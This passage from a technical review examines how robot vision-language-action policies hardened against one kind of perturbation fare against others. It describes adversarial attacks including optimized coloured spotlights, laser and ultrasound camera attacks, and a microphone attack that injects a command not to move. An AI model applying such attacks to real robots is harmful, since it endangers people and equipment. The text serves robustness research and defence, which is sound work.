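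LIBERO-Plus itself allows a check on this, because its test includes changes to the starting pose and the retraining data did not. Success under changed starting poses rose from 21.7% to 30.3%, with gains in all four groups of tasks. With 1,550 test cases, this is not chance. However, versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained separately on each group, without any altered scenes, already scored 31.9%, so retraining may have restored performance that was lost by training on all the tasks together. On the newer suite, the score under changed starting poses was almost the same before retraining (57.5%) and after (57.9%).

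Obstacles that the robot must avoid remain difficult even when the training data include them. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) placed objects where the arm would normally move and used a motion planner to produce demonstrations that go around them. They trained policies on 8,000 demonstrations in cluttered scenes and 8,000 in clean ones. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 70% of the time in clean scenes and 61% in clutter. They also recorded collisions, because a robot that knocks over objects around it can still complete its task and count as a success.

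### Two kinds of camera shift

Results on the suites differ most for camera changes. The retrained policy gained 37 points on LIBERO-Plus but did no better than the comparison policy on the static camera shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, in any group of tasks. The last column is for a third version of OpenVLA-OFT, which uses the external camera but no wrist camera.

| LIBERO tasks | Comparison policy | Retrained policy | No wrist camera |
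|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% |
| Object | 3.3% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Spatial | 41.7% | 38.3% | 93.3% |
| Long | 10.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, and under its camera changes the third version, which has no wrist camera, succeeded 10.4% of the time, against 55.6% for the comparison policy. On the newer suite, the third version averages 65.0% and the comparison policy 13.8%. If the newer suite's shift affected only the external camera, the policy that depends entirely on that camera should be affected most. The shift therefore probably disturbs the wrist camera, or the relation between the two cameras, in many of the tasks. This is consistent with the suite's definition, which allows offsets between cameras and varies the affected camera from case to case.

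The explanation doesn't fit every model. π0 receives several camera images, but its success rate fell only from 63.8% to 58.8% under this shift.

If the explanation is right for OpenVLA-OFT, the retraining covered a different family of changes from the test, even though both are labeled camera changes. The retraining might even have done some harm. If the external view keeps changing in training while the wrist view is left unaltered, a policy would probably learn to rely more on the wrist view. That would help when the external camera moves and hurt when the wrist camera does. The retrained policy averages 9.6% under the newer shift, about 4 points below the comparison policy, but the difference is too small to establish that this happened.

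Testing on a single suite would not have revealed any of this. Fei and colleagues kept their training and test scenes separate, using training viewpoints that differed from the test viewpoints by 5 degrees, for instance, and different textures and noise settings. This prevents the policy from memorising the test scenes, but the same people designed both sets, so both reflect the same idea of what a camera change is.

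### Familiar changes in new tasks

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports its own retraining experiment with π0.5. It covers five kinds of change, each in a static and a runtime version. For each of these ten versions, the researchers collected ten demonstrations on each of eight training tasks, 800 in total. They retrained the policy on a mix of these and 800 normal demonstrations, then tested it on the same five kinds of change in the eight test tasks.

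| Change | Before retraining | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target position | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Destination position | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Robot's pose | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |

The researchers conclude that robustness transfers well to changes in the destination's position but remains limited for changes in camera calibration. This matches the success rates after retraining, but the gains suggest the opposite, because retraining added only about 2 points for the destination and nearly 13 for the camera.

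Obstacles account for more than two thirds of the average gain of 22 points. The average gain on the other four kinds of change was about 9 points. One possible reason for the difference is that obstacles in different tasks call for a similar detour, such as lifting the object higher, so practice on one task carries over to the next. A moved target requires a different reach every time. Without this retraining, LingBot-VA, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop, succeeded about 90% of the time with both static and runtime obstacles.

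The experiment holds out tasks but not families of perturbations. The tasks are only partly new, because the 800 normal demonstrations include 20 from each of the eight test tasks. The policy had practised the test tasks without changes and the changes in other tasks, and the test required it to combine the two. The experiment also had no control policy trained only on the normal demonstrations, so some of the smaller gains could come from additional practice.

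The researchers could use the same data to test whether robustness transfers from one kind of change to another. They could retrain π0.5 on four of the five kinds, test it on the fifth, and repeat this with each kind left out in turn. If training with obstacles, moved targets and shifted cameras helped a policy handle a displaced robot arm, that would be evidence that it had learned something more general than a response to each change.

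### Several changes at once

A robot outside the laboratory will often meet several changes together. As described earlier, OpenVLA-OFT does worse under pairs of changes than the product rule predicts. Fei and colleagues report results for all 15 pairs of six kinds of change, and the size of the shortfall varies. Success was 85.8% with a changed background and 57.3% with a moved camera. The rule predicts about 51% with both, but success was only 37.7%. This was the largest gap, and the smallest were between 3 and 4 points. In a chi-squared test, 12 of the 15 gaps were significant at the 5% level, and the other three all involved lighting.

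This kind of gap could arise if the policy relies on one cue when another becomes unreliable. For instance, a familiar table and wall might help it locate objects after the camera has moved, and changing the background would remove that help. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports much steeper falls, with success dropping to about 12% when changes that policies handle well one at a time are combined. Some of these results are hard to believe. The table gives π0.5's success rates on four of the pairs.

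| Pair of changes | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered opening, new object colour | 70.0% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Dropped object, reworded instruction | 65.3% | 94.2% | 17.5% |
| Resized target, new table texture | 80.8% | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Blocked destination, displaced arm | 19.8% | 78.3% | 73.8% |

The 12.5% in the first row is one eighth, and the suite has eight test tasks. The researchers ran five policies of quite different designs on this pair and on two other combinations with the same altered opening. All 15 results lie between 9.2% and 12.9%, as one would expect if one task remained possible and the other seven became nearly impossible for any policy. No other combination in the suite produces this pattern. Repainting an object should not have such an effect, particularly on Cosmos Policy, which succeeded 99.2% of the time with the new colour alone and 12.9%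 with both changes.

A fault in how the researchers combined the altered opening with other changes would explain these numbers better than a weakness that all five policies happen to share. Results for each task would show which explanation is right, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives only averages for combinations. The researchers reviewed each individual change six times to make sure the task was still possible, but they describe no such review for the combinations.

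The last row of the table is strange in the opposite direction. Blocking the destination reduces π0.5's success to 19.8%, but blocking it and also displacing the arm leaves success at 73.8%. Adding a second disturbance should not make the task so much easier. All five policies show the same reversal, with scores close to those for the displaced arm alone. Perhaps the obstruction was milder in the combined test, or absent. The combined tests don't seem to use the same changes as the single ones, so comparing them can't show how robustness to separate changes combines.

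The more ordinary pairs of changes agree better with the results from LIBERO-Plus. When a resized target is combined with a new table texture, or a degraded image with a reworded instruction, the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are 1 to 9 percentage points lower than they would be if the two changes acted independently. Results from both suites therefore support a moderate extra loss when changes coincide, rather than a general collapse.

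Neither group tested combined changes on a policy that it had retrained on each change separately. Their results show that combinations are harder than the single changes suggest, but not whether such retraining prepares a policy for both changes at once. The retrained policy of Fei and colleagues would be a good candidate for that test because it was retrained on moved cameras and image noise in separate demonstrations. They have already measured how the original OpenVLA-OFT performs when the two occur together, and it succeeds only 36.7% of the time.

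## Visual perturbations, and transfer between vision, language and action

A robot arm can miss a mug because of noise in its camera image, a confusing instruction or a worn motor that moves the arm too far. Because a VLA is a single model that turns images and instructions into motor commands, retraining it on one kind of disturbance could make it more or less robust to the others. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed test of this in *RobustVLA*, because they trained one version of π0 only on altered actions and another only on altered inputs.

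### One loss for actions and one for inputs

Guo and colleagues tested each version on the LIBERO tasks under 17 perturbations. Five change the motor commands, for example by adding a constant bias or occasional large spikes. Six change the camera image by adding random noise, dead pixels or blur, altering the colours, or rotating or shifting the image. Three change the instruction by using synonyms, using a new sentence structure, or adding typing errors and irrelevant phrases. The other three are a push on the robot, irrelevant objects and changing light.

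Both of their training losses modify flow matching, the procedure by which π0 produces actions. Ordinary training minimizes

$$\lVert v(A^\tau, o) - u \rVert^2, \qquad A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad u = \varepsilon - A$$

Here A is a demonstrated chunk of actions, ε is random noise, and τ sets how much of each goes into the mixture A^τ. The network v learns to predict u, the difference between the noise and the action chunk, from this mixture and the observation o.

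The loss for actions adds a small change δ to the demonstrated action and looks for the δ that the network fits worst:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 0.03}\ \lVert v(\hat A^\tau, o) - (u - \delta) \rVert^2$$

where Â^τ is the mixture made from A + δ. The search takes three gradient steps, and no component of δ may exceed 0.03. Training on this loss is only loosely related to practising with a faulty motor. The demonstrations are fixed recordings, so the robot never carries out the altered action and the policy never observes where that action would have left the arm. Guo and colleagues compare the effect to label smoothing, which makes a network less certain of any single answer.

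The loss for inputs applies a perturbation ω to the observation but keeps the same target:

$$\lVert v(A^\tau, \omega(o)) - u \rVert^2$$

This trains the policy to act as if nothing had happened to the image or the instruction, which is appropriate as long as the correct action is still the same. At each training step, an algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB) picks the kind of perturbation with the highest score

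$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

where rᵢ measures how much perturbation i has recently increased the loss, n is the number of steps so far and nᵢ is the number of times UCB has picked i. The algorithm favours harmful perturbations but keeps returning to neglected ones. A second gradient search then adds faint noise to the pixels, up to about 3% of the brightness range.

### Policies hardened on one side only

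The table gives average success rates for each group of perturbations.

| Perturbations in the test | π0 | Action loss only | Input loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands (5) | 44.5% | 52.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera image (6) | 62.6% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Instruction (3) | 80.9% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 88.5% |

Input training transferred to altered motor commands, raising the average success rate by 4 points. Most of this gain came from one perturbation, a constant bias, under which success rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. But the benefit overlaps with that of the action loss, since adding the input loss to a policy that already trains on the action loss raises this average by only half a point.

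In the other direction, action training barely changed the average for camera images, but the results for individual perturbations include large gains and losses. The last column is for a version trained on randomly chosen input perturbations, without the action loss.

| Perturbation in the test | π0 | Action loss only | Input loss only | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 40.8% | 90.8% | 54.5% |
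| Altered colours | 61.7% | 53.9% | 58.7% | 54.0% |
| Image rotation | 73.3% | 64.1% | 94.0% | 85.9% |
| Image shift | 74.6% | 63.2% | 89.2% | 72.3% |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1% | 91.2% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Typing errors and irrelevant phrases | 79.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 56.7% |

Guo and colleagues cite the result for dead pixels as evidence that training for robustness in one channel can help in others. They suggest that action training counteracts the drift that a noisy image causes in the robot's movements. However, the same training lowered success by 8 to 11 points when the image was shifted, rotated or recoloured, and their explanation doesn't account for these losses.

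Some of these differences may not be caused by the action loss. The results for π0 come from its publicly released model, while the other versions had 30,000 steps of new training, which could change a policy's behaviour even if the training included no perturbations. Guo and colleagues also report only one result per version and don't estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

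The instruction results are the hardest to interpret because neither loss improved the average by itself, but the two together raised it by almost 8 points. The version trained on the input loss alone did worse than π0 in all three instruction tests, though it should have improved on reworded instructions if that loss had included them. UCB may have picked a different mix of perturbations in the two training runs, or results may vary this much between repeated runs.

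### Random perturbations that weaken the use of language

Training on random input perturbations reduced success most under perturbations outside the image channel. Success fell by 22.5 points with typing errors and irrelevant phrases, 12.4 points with a new sentence structure, and 12.3 points with irrelevant objects on the table. The policy trained this way averaged 61.8% across all 17 perturbations, slightly below π0's 62.6%, even though it gained 34 points with dead pixels and 13 with image noise.

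Guo and colleagues think that it overfitted to a few easy perturbations. In support, the version with the input loss and UCB averaged 71.7%, though the comparison isn't exact because the input loss also includes the search for pixel noise. Removing only UCB from the full method is a closer test, and it lowered the average from 76.6% to 69.3%. It also lowered success with shifted images from 92.7% to 62.3%, 12 points worse than π0. Choosing the right kinds of perturbation to train on therefore made a large difference, even for perturbations of the camera image.

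### The claim about unseen forces

Guo and colleagues say their method also generalizes to perturbations absent from training, and give the example of an external force, a 200-newton push applied to the robot for about five steps at intervals of 40 to 50 steps. Success rose from 37.1% with π0 to 40.8% with the full method. The action loss alone gave 39.0% and the input loss alone gave 37.9%. With OpenVLA as the base model, the full method raised success from 15.0% to 18.2%.

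An increase of 3.7 points is hard to assess because the paper doesn't give the number of trials. Chance could explain it if there were 500 trials per condition, but with 2,000 it would probably be real. The similar gain on OpenVLA makes a small effect more plausible. Even so, the hardened π0 fails in almost 60% of attempts, and the improvement is less than half the average gain under altered motor commands.

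The push also resembles a perturbation of the motor commands, since both move the arm away from where the policy would have moved it. The test is therefore less demanding than, for example, a test of transfer from vision to language.

The method's overall gain on π0 is 14 points, but it is unclear how much of that is transfer. The appendix describes all 17 test perturbations but doesn't list which ones the input loss used in training. Guo and colleagues call only the external force unseen and describe training the policy to act consistently under both altered images and reworded instructions, so most of the gain probably comes from perturbations of the same kinds as in training.

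The action tests provide some evidence that robustness transfers to perturbations larger than those used in retraining. A constant bias of 0.03 is at the limit of the adversary's budget, if both use the same scale. When Guo and colleagues halved the budget to 0.015, retraining still raised success under that bias from 23.0% to 38.5%, compared with 42.3% at the full budget. Doubling the budget to 0.06 gave 43.7%, but lowered success without perturbations from 95.5% to 93.9%.

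Guo and colleagues also tested the full method on a real robot arm, after fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Under disturbances that included a neon light, a miscalibrated motor and spoken instructions in dialect, its success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. Part of π0's weakness came from having so few demonstrations. On one task, π0's success rate under these disturbances rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while the hardened policy's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. The real-robot tests left out external forces because these could have damaged the robot.

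### Filtering the image without retraining

Guo and colleagues also report that a defence for vision brings no robustness in other channels. Their evidence comes from BYOVLA, a method by Hancock, Ren and Majumdar that finds task-irrelevant parts of the image that the policy is sensitive to and paints over them while the robot is working. BYOVLA raised π0's success by 22.3 points with dead pixels and by an average of 4.0 points over the six image perturbations, but its average effect outside vision was zero.

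This result doesn't show that visual robustness fails to transfer after retraining, because BYOVLA doesn't retrain the policy. It only edits the image the policy receives, so the policy responds to instructions and motor errors exactly as before.

The results on OpenVLA also differ. There, BYOVLA raised success by 10.4 points with a new sentence structure and by 13.3 points with typing errors and irrelevant phrases, but lowered it slightly with synonyms. Removing distractions from the image may leave fewer objects that a confusing instruction could refer to. If so, a defence applied to the image can compensate for a disturbance in the instruction without changing the policy.

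Retraining can also be confined to one part of a VLA. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted π0.5 to new camera viewpoints by scaling and shifting the output of its visual encoder. They used one demonstration per task and trained only about 4,000 parameters. Success from the new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. The part of the model that produces actions must already have been working well enough, and the main problem was how the encoder represented the scene. This kind of repair gives little reason to expect the model to handle a faulty motor better. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the action part fully and the vision-language part with small added updates, so their training could affect every channel.

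### A spotlight and a policy that stops using colour

Hardening can also remove information the policy needs within a single channel. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) studies this with a coloured spotlight. The adversary chooses the light's colour, intensity, height and beam width, which stay fixed while the robot works. It tries 300 settings in simulation and favours those that make the robot fail and push the arm far from its normal path.

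The optimized spotlight reduced the success rate of an unhardened SmolVLA policy to zero in all three LIBERO suites tested, from 81.2% on Spatial, 89.4% on Object and 58.4% on Long. A randomly chosen spotlight lowered it to between 7.8% and 22.4%. OpenVLA was only slightly more resistant to the optimized spotlight, with success rates between 1.6% and 11.2%.

As a defence, they trained SmolVLA on images with randomly altered colours. The alterations rotated the hue by any amount, multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and slightly changed contrast and sharpness. This policy succeeded 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of the time under the optimized spotlight, close to its success rates in normal light.

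This is a clear case of transfer between families of visual perturbations. The training alterations change the whole image, while a spotlight falls unevenly and creates shadows and reflections. However, on two of the three suites, the optimized light did no more damage to the hardened policy than random ones. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers repeated the search against that policy. If they reused lights optimized for the original policy, an adaptive attack might do more damage.

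The researchers then tested both policies on grey images. The original policy's success rate fell to zero on the Spatial and Long tasks and to 10.0% on Object. The hardened policy did about as well as it had in colour, with success rates of 80.1%, 47.8% and 90.5% respectively. The researchers concluded that it had learned to discard colour.

The grey test can't establish that by itself, because the policy had been trained on images whose saturation was multiplied by a number near zero, which makes them almost grey. It may have learned to do the task without colour when there was none and still use colour when it was available. A task that is impossible without colour provides stronger evidence.

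### Choosing between a red ball and a blue ball

Watanabe and colleagues had policies on a real arm pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, and used a task with only one ball for comparison. They also trained policies with their own defence, ChromaGuard, which applies the same alterations to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but leaves the hue unchanged. The table gives success rates in normal light, then under the spotlight.

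| Policy and training | One ball | Red or blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no alterations | 67.5% / 0.0% | 78.8% / 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, all colour alterations | 77.5% / 67.5% | 48.8% / 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% / 67.5% | 95.0% / 88.8% |
| π0.5, no alterations | 77.5% / 25.0% | 47.5% / 18.8% |
| π0.5, all colour alterations | 77.5% / 77.5% | 40.0% / 47.5% |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0% / 77.5% | 51.3% / 55.0% |

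With one ball, the two defences protect SmolVLA equally well. With two balls, training on all colour alterations reduces success in normal light from 78.8% to 48.8%. The paper also gives the share of failures in which the robot took the wrong ball, so readers can calculate how each set of 80 trials in normal light ended.

| Policy and training | Right ball | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
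| SmolVLA, no alterations | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA, all colour alterations | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| π0.5, no alterations | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| π0.5, all colour alterations | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 41 | 39 | 0 |

After training on all colour alterations, SmolVLA no longer reliably chose the ball specified in the instruction, and its choices were right about as often as chance. It did become better at picking up a ball, and failures other than choosing the wrong one fell from 15 to 4. A test with one ball would have shown only this improvement.

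All three π0.5 policies also chose at about chance level, including the one trained without colour alterations. Since π0.5 hadn't learned to use colour in this task, it is a poor test of whether hardening destroys that ability. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause. The π0.5 results do support their other claim, that both defences protect against the spotlight when colour doesn't matter.

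A further test of SmolVLA with red and pink objects indicates that a policy can keep using features that training varies. These colours have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard varies widely. Yet SmolVLA with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials in normal light, compared with 65.0% without alterations and 50.0% with all of them. Under the spotlight, it succeeded in 72.5% of trials and chose the wrong colour in every failure.

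One possible reason is that the alterations apply to the whole image. If saturation rises or falls everywhere, the red object usually still looks more saturated than the pink one beside it, so the policy can compare them. But a random hue rotation can turn the red ball blue and the blue ball some other colour while the instruction still refers to the red one, so the image no longer reliably shows which ball is correct.

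The researchers also held other properties fixed to see which alterations protect against the spotlight. Removing changes in sharpness lowered success under the spotlight from 88.8% to 62.5%, even though a spotlight doesn't directly blur or sharpen an image. Narrowing the ranges for saturation and brightness lowered it to 45.0%. With hue fixed, none of these versions chose the wrong ball in normal light. Each version had only 40 trials, but these two drops are too large to be chance variation in the trials.

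Watanabe and colleagues describe ChromaGuard as adversarial training, and its formal objective includes a search for the worst alteration. They found that this search took too much computation for a VLA, so they drew the alterations at random, as they did in the training that varied hue. Both defences are therefore domain randomization, and the choice of perturbations caused the loss of colour without any adversary. A search over the same alterations could have the same effect or a stronger one, since it might select the hue changes that cause the policy to make the most errors.

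### Attacks on cameras and microphones

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a wider range of visual disturbances. They simulated six physical attacks on cameras, including lasers that blind the sensor or add coloured stripes, electromagnetic interference that damages the transmitted image, and ultrasound that makes the image stabilizer blur the picture. Two further attacks target the microphone that picks up the robot's instructions, one by drowning out the instruction and the other by adding a command not to move.

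For the defence, 30% of the training data consisted of attacked images, with the type of camera attack and its strength chosen at random. The tests then used the same six attacks at medium strength. The table gives OpenVLA's average success over the four LIBERO suites.

| Attack on the camera | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Projected image | 42.5% | 45.2% |
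| Electromagnetic stripes | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Laser stripes | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1% | 44.4% |

Lu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to out-of-distribution perturbations. The attacks are unlike ordinary camera noise, but every type in the test was also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new type. It does show that training on one type of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to it. Success with projected images rose by less than 3 percentage points, and on the Long tasks it fell from 14.0% to 11.8%.

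Lu and colleagues do not report testing the retrained policies against the microphone attacks, which could have shown whether robustness transfers from vision to language. It is hard to predict whether retraining would make these attacks more or less effective. When the instruction was missing, the original OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97.6% of the time on the Object tasks, where the scene reveals what to do, but only 10.2% of the time on the Goal tasks. Training on damaged images might make a policy rely more on the instruction, which would help when the camera fails but could make a false command more dangerous.

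They also tested the defence only in simulation, where the attacks were sometimes much weaker than in reality. Before retraining, π0 succeeded between 74.6% and 97.8% of the time under a medium-strength projected image in simulation. On a real arm, using attack settings found in simulation, it succeeded in one of ten trials.

### Relying on fewer cameras

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on moving patch defences between tasks, cite a 2026 study by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen of view collapse, a failure that occurs in multi-camera VLAs under adversarial training. The name suggests that the policy stops making proper use of some of its cameras, much as SmolVLA stopped using colour.

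Policies can already be unbalanced in this way before hardening. *MaskVLA* (2026) reports that multi-camera policies rely so heavily on the main camera that they fail when something blocks or moves its view. It hides the main view at random during training so that the policy also has to learn from the wrist camera. The OpenVLA-OFT policy that Fei and colleagues retrained on altered scenes may have developed a similar problem, since it did much worse than the comparison policy when a camera cut out during the Object tasks.

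Tests with image patches are a poor way to detect whether a policy ignores one of its cameras. On the LIBERO-Long tasks, the patch-hardened OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 86.8% of the time with an old patch on the main camera and 90.8% with one on the wrist camera, not much more often than with patches on both. These rates could mean that the policy uses both cameras well, or that it ignores one and has learned to tolerate patches on the other. Covering each camera in turn, before and after hardening, would distinguish these possibilities.

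## Why hardening against one family helps or harms against another

Hardening a policy against one family of perturbations has sometimes helped against another, sometimes made no difference and sometimes done harm. Four explanations account for most of these results, and several can apply to the same policy:

- **Shared failure:** both families lead the robot into the same kind of trouble, so one learned recovery works for both.
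- **Discarded information:** the policy learns to ignore a signal that the perturbations corrupt, then fails when it needs that signal.
- **Conflicting demands:** the best response to one family is a bad response to the other.
- **Narrow fit:** the policy learns to resist only what one particular search tends to find.

Much of the thinking about why hardening against one family of attacks helps or harms against another comes from image classification, where researchers can compare many attacks with few resources. Kang and colleagues trained networks to recognise 100 categories of photographs, hardened each network against one type of attack, and tested it against all five types. Three of the types change pixel values. L∞ attacks limit the change to any one pixel, L1 attacks limit the sum of all the changes, and L2 attacks limit the square root of the sum of their squares. Of the other two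 types, one warps the image and the other alters its JPEG-compressed form.

Training against strong warping lowered accuracy against every other type. Training against L2 attacks worked much better. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but higher accuracy against the other four types. The attack family used in training therefore affects how widely a defence works, but Kang and colleagues didn't test why.

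### Shared failure

A recovery behavior learned against one family of perturbations can help against another only if both families push the robot into similar states, the policy can tell from its observations that something is wrong, and the same correction works in both cases. An image classifier can't recover this way because its output doesn't affect the next image it receives.

*STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes evidence for the first of these conditions. Visual and language perturbations both cause early errors in a VLA's actions, and the errors accumulate until the robot is far off course, especially in long tasks. If a noisy image and a confusing instruction both leave the gripper 3 cm to the left of a mug, learning to approach the mug again from there would help with both.

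A policy's ability to recover from mistakes can greatly affect its performance. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step of a 200-step task. If one mistake spoils every later step, the average attempt contains about 19 bad steps, compared with about one if the policy recovers within five steps. Guo and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why π0, which learned from fixed recordings, tolerates so little motor noise. Its success rate fell to 52.4% with noise at 2.5% of the maximum command, and to zero with noise at 5%.

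If this explanation is right, transfer should be positive and strongest between families that cause similar physical errors, and a hardened policy should recover better from a bad state even when no perturbation is acting. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies a related question, whether a VLA recovers after a visual perturbation disappears. It cites earlier work in which a VLA recovered less well the longer a joint fault had lasted, so a learned recovery may help only if it starts early.

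The humanoid trained against false sensor readings and motor errors walked better on sand and gravel, plausibly because those perturbations and the terrain cause similar failures. However, the researchers didn't compare the states that led to falls in training with those that led to falls on real terrain. Practised recovery can't explain some other gains. For example, Guo and colleagues' policy was hardened only against perturbed actions but also did better with dead pixels, even though it trained on fixed recordings and so never practised recovery.

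### Discarded information

A policy often has several signals that indicate the correct action. If perturbations make one of them unreliable during training, the policy can reduce its errors by relying on the others. It should then resist other perturbations of the same signal, but do worse when something corrupts the remaining signals or when the task requires the signal it ignores. The clearest robotic example is SmolVLA, which stopped using colour after training with random hues.

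Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, studied this in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail such as grain and sharp edges, and low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness. Random noise contains far more high-frequency content than ordinary photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies. The table gives accuracy on small photographs from ten categories. The last column is for a network whose input images are filtered to remove fine detail.

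| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on random noise | Adversarial training | Fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

Training on noise and adversarial training both improved accuracy on images with noise or blur but reduced it on images with fog. The filtered network showed the same pattern, which is good evidence for the explanation because the filter kept it from using fine detail. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on images with altered contrast by 5 points, but this was less than the 9-point drop on unaltered images, so only the fog result suggests a specific weakness.

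Yin and colleagues also found that training on one perturbation can make a network less robust to another with the same mix of frequencies, which the frequency account doesn't predict. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because so much of an image's content is in them.

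Later work also makes it harder to apply these results directly to robots. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. A VLA with a large pretrained visual encoder may therefore not share the weaknesses of a network trained on small photographs.

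Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether the problem also occurs when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. The policies played Atari video games from the screen image. Some of them had been hardened with two published training methods, so that small pixel changes would not alter their preferred action. When Korkmaz changed the image's brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, the hardened policies did worse than ordinary ones over a wide range of strengths. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the pixel values made a hardened policy lose nearly its whole score but hardly affected an ordinary one.

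Korkmaz also compared the policies on two games with each change at a fixed strength. These results are less informative because all the policies lost at least 88% of their score under every change except blur, which makes them hard to rank. With blur, in the game BankHeist, one hardened policy lost 0.3% of its score, while the other lost 98.5% and the ordinary policy lost 98.3%. Resisting blur but being weak to brightness fits the frequency account, and Korkmaz offers a similar explanation, but the difference between the two hardened policies shows that the training method matters too.

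Feedback alone doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The game-playing policy received a new image after each action, but the perturbation altered every image, so looking again gave it no better information. A robot with a permanently miscalibrated camera has the same difficulty, although its working joint sensors may let it correct some errors. If the disturbance is brief, the robot also receives good images before and after it.

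### Conflicting demands

In the earlier cart example, cancelling the whole error at once was the best response to pushes but made the cart unstable with a much stronger motor, so no fixed setting was best for both. When two families conflict like this, even a policy trained on both will do worse on at least one of them than a policy specialised for it. A larger model might help if the policy lacks capacity, but not if it lacks the information to choose the right response.

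Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their model, a classifier has to guess a label y, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. It receives one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀, and d weak features:

$$x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\ 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

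where α is a positive constant. Each weak feature says very little about y, but their sum can say a lot. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each has a mean of only 0.02 or −0.02, yet the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

One adversary may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04 in this example, which is enough to make all the weak features look as if they came from the opposite label but hardly affects x₀. The other adversary may make changes whose absolute values add up to at most 2. It can reverse x₀ but has little effect on the sum of 10,000 weak features. Relying on x₀ therefore protects a classifier against the first adversary but exposes it to the second, and relying on the sum does the reverse.

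No classifier can resist both attacks. Suppose the label is +1 and the first adversary reverses the weak features. The strong feature, x₀, still usually indicates +1, but the weak ones now indicate −1. If the label is −1 and the second adversary reverses x₀, the classifier receives inputs with exactly the same distribution. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%, no better than guessing, regardless of the network's size or the amount of training data.

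The conflict was milder on real images. On photographs from ten categories, a network hardened against L∞ attacks was 71.0% accurate under those attacks, and one hardened against L1 attacks was 66.2% accurate under those. A network trained on both was 61.1% accurate against whichever attack was worse for each image, about 5 points below the 66.2% that might be possible without a conflict. It classified all its training images correctly even under attack, so it had enough capacity to fit them but had difficulty generalizing to new images.

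Despite this conflict, training on either attack helped against the other. L1 training raised accuracy under L∞ attacks from zero to 53.4%, and L∞ training raised accuracy under L1 attacks from zero to about 19%. Hardening an unhardened model against one attack can therefore also help against another, even when there is a trade-off between the best possible defences against each.

Tramèr and Boneh also point out that some conflicts are avoidable. When an attack rotates or shifts an image, it leaves black areas at the edges, so a network could detect the attack and switch to a suitable response. Their jointly trained network didn't learn to do this. Robots may have more ways to detect a perturbation, because they can gather information by acting. For instance, a small test movement could reveal that a motor is too strong, and a policy with memory could then correct for it. The theorem applies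 to a robot only while it can't distinguish the two cases from its observations.

### Errors in robot controllers

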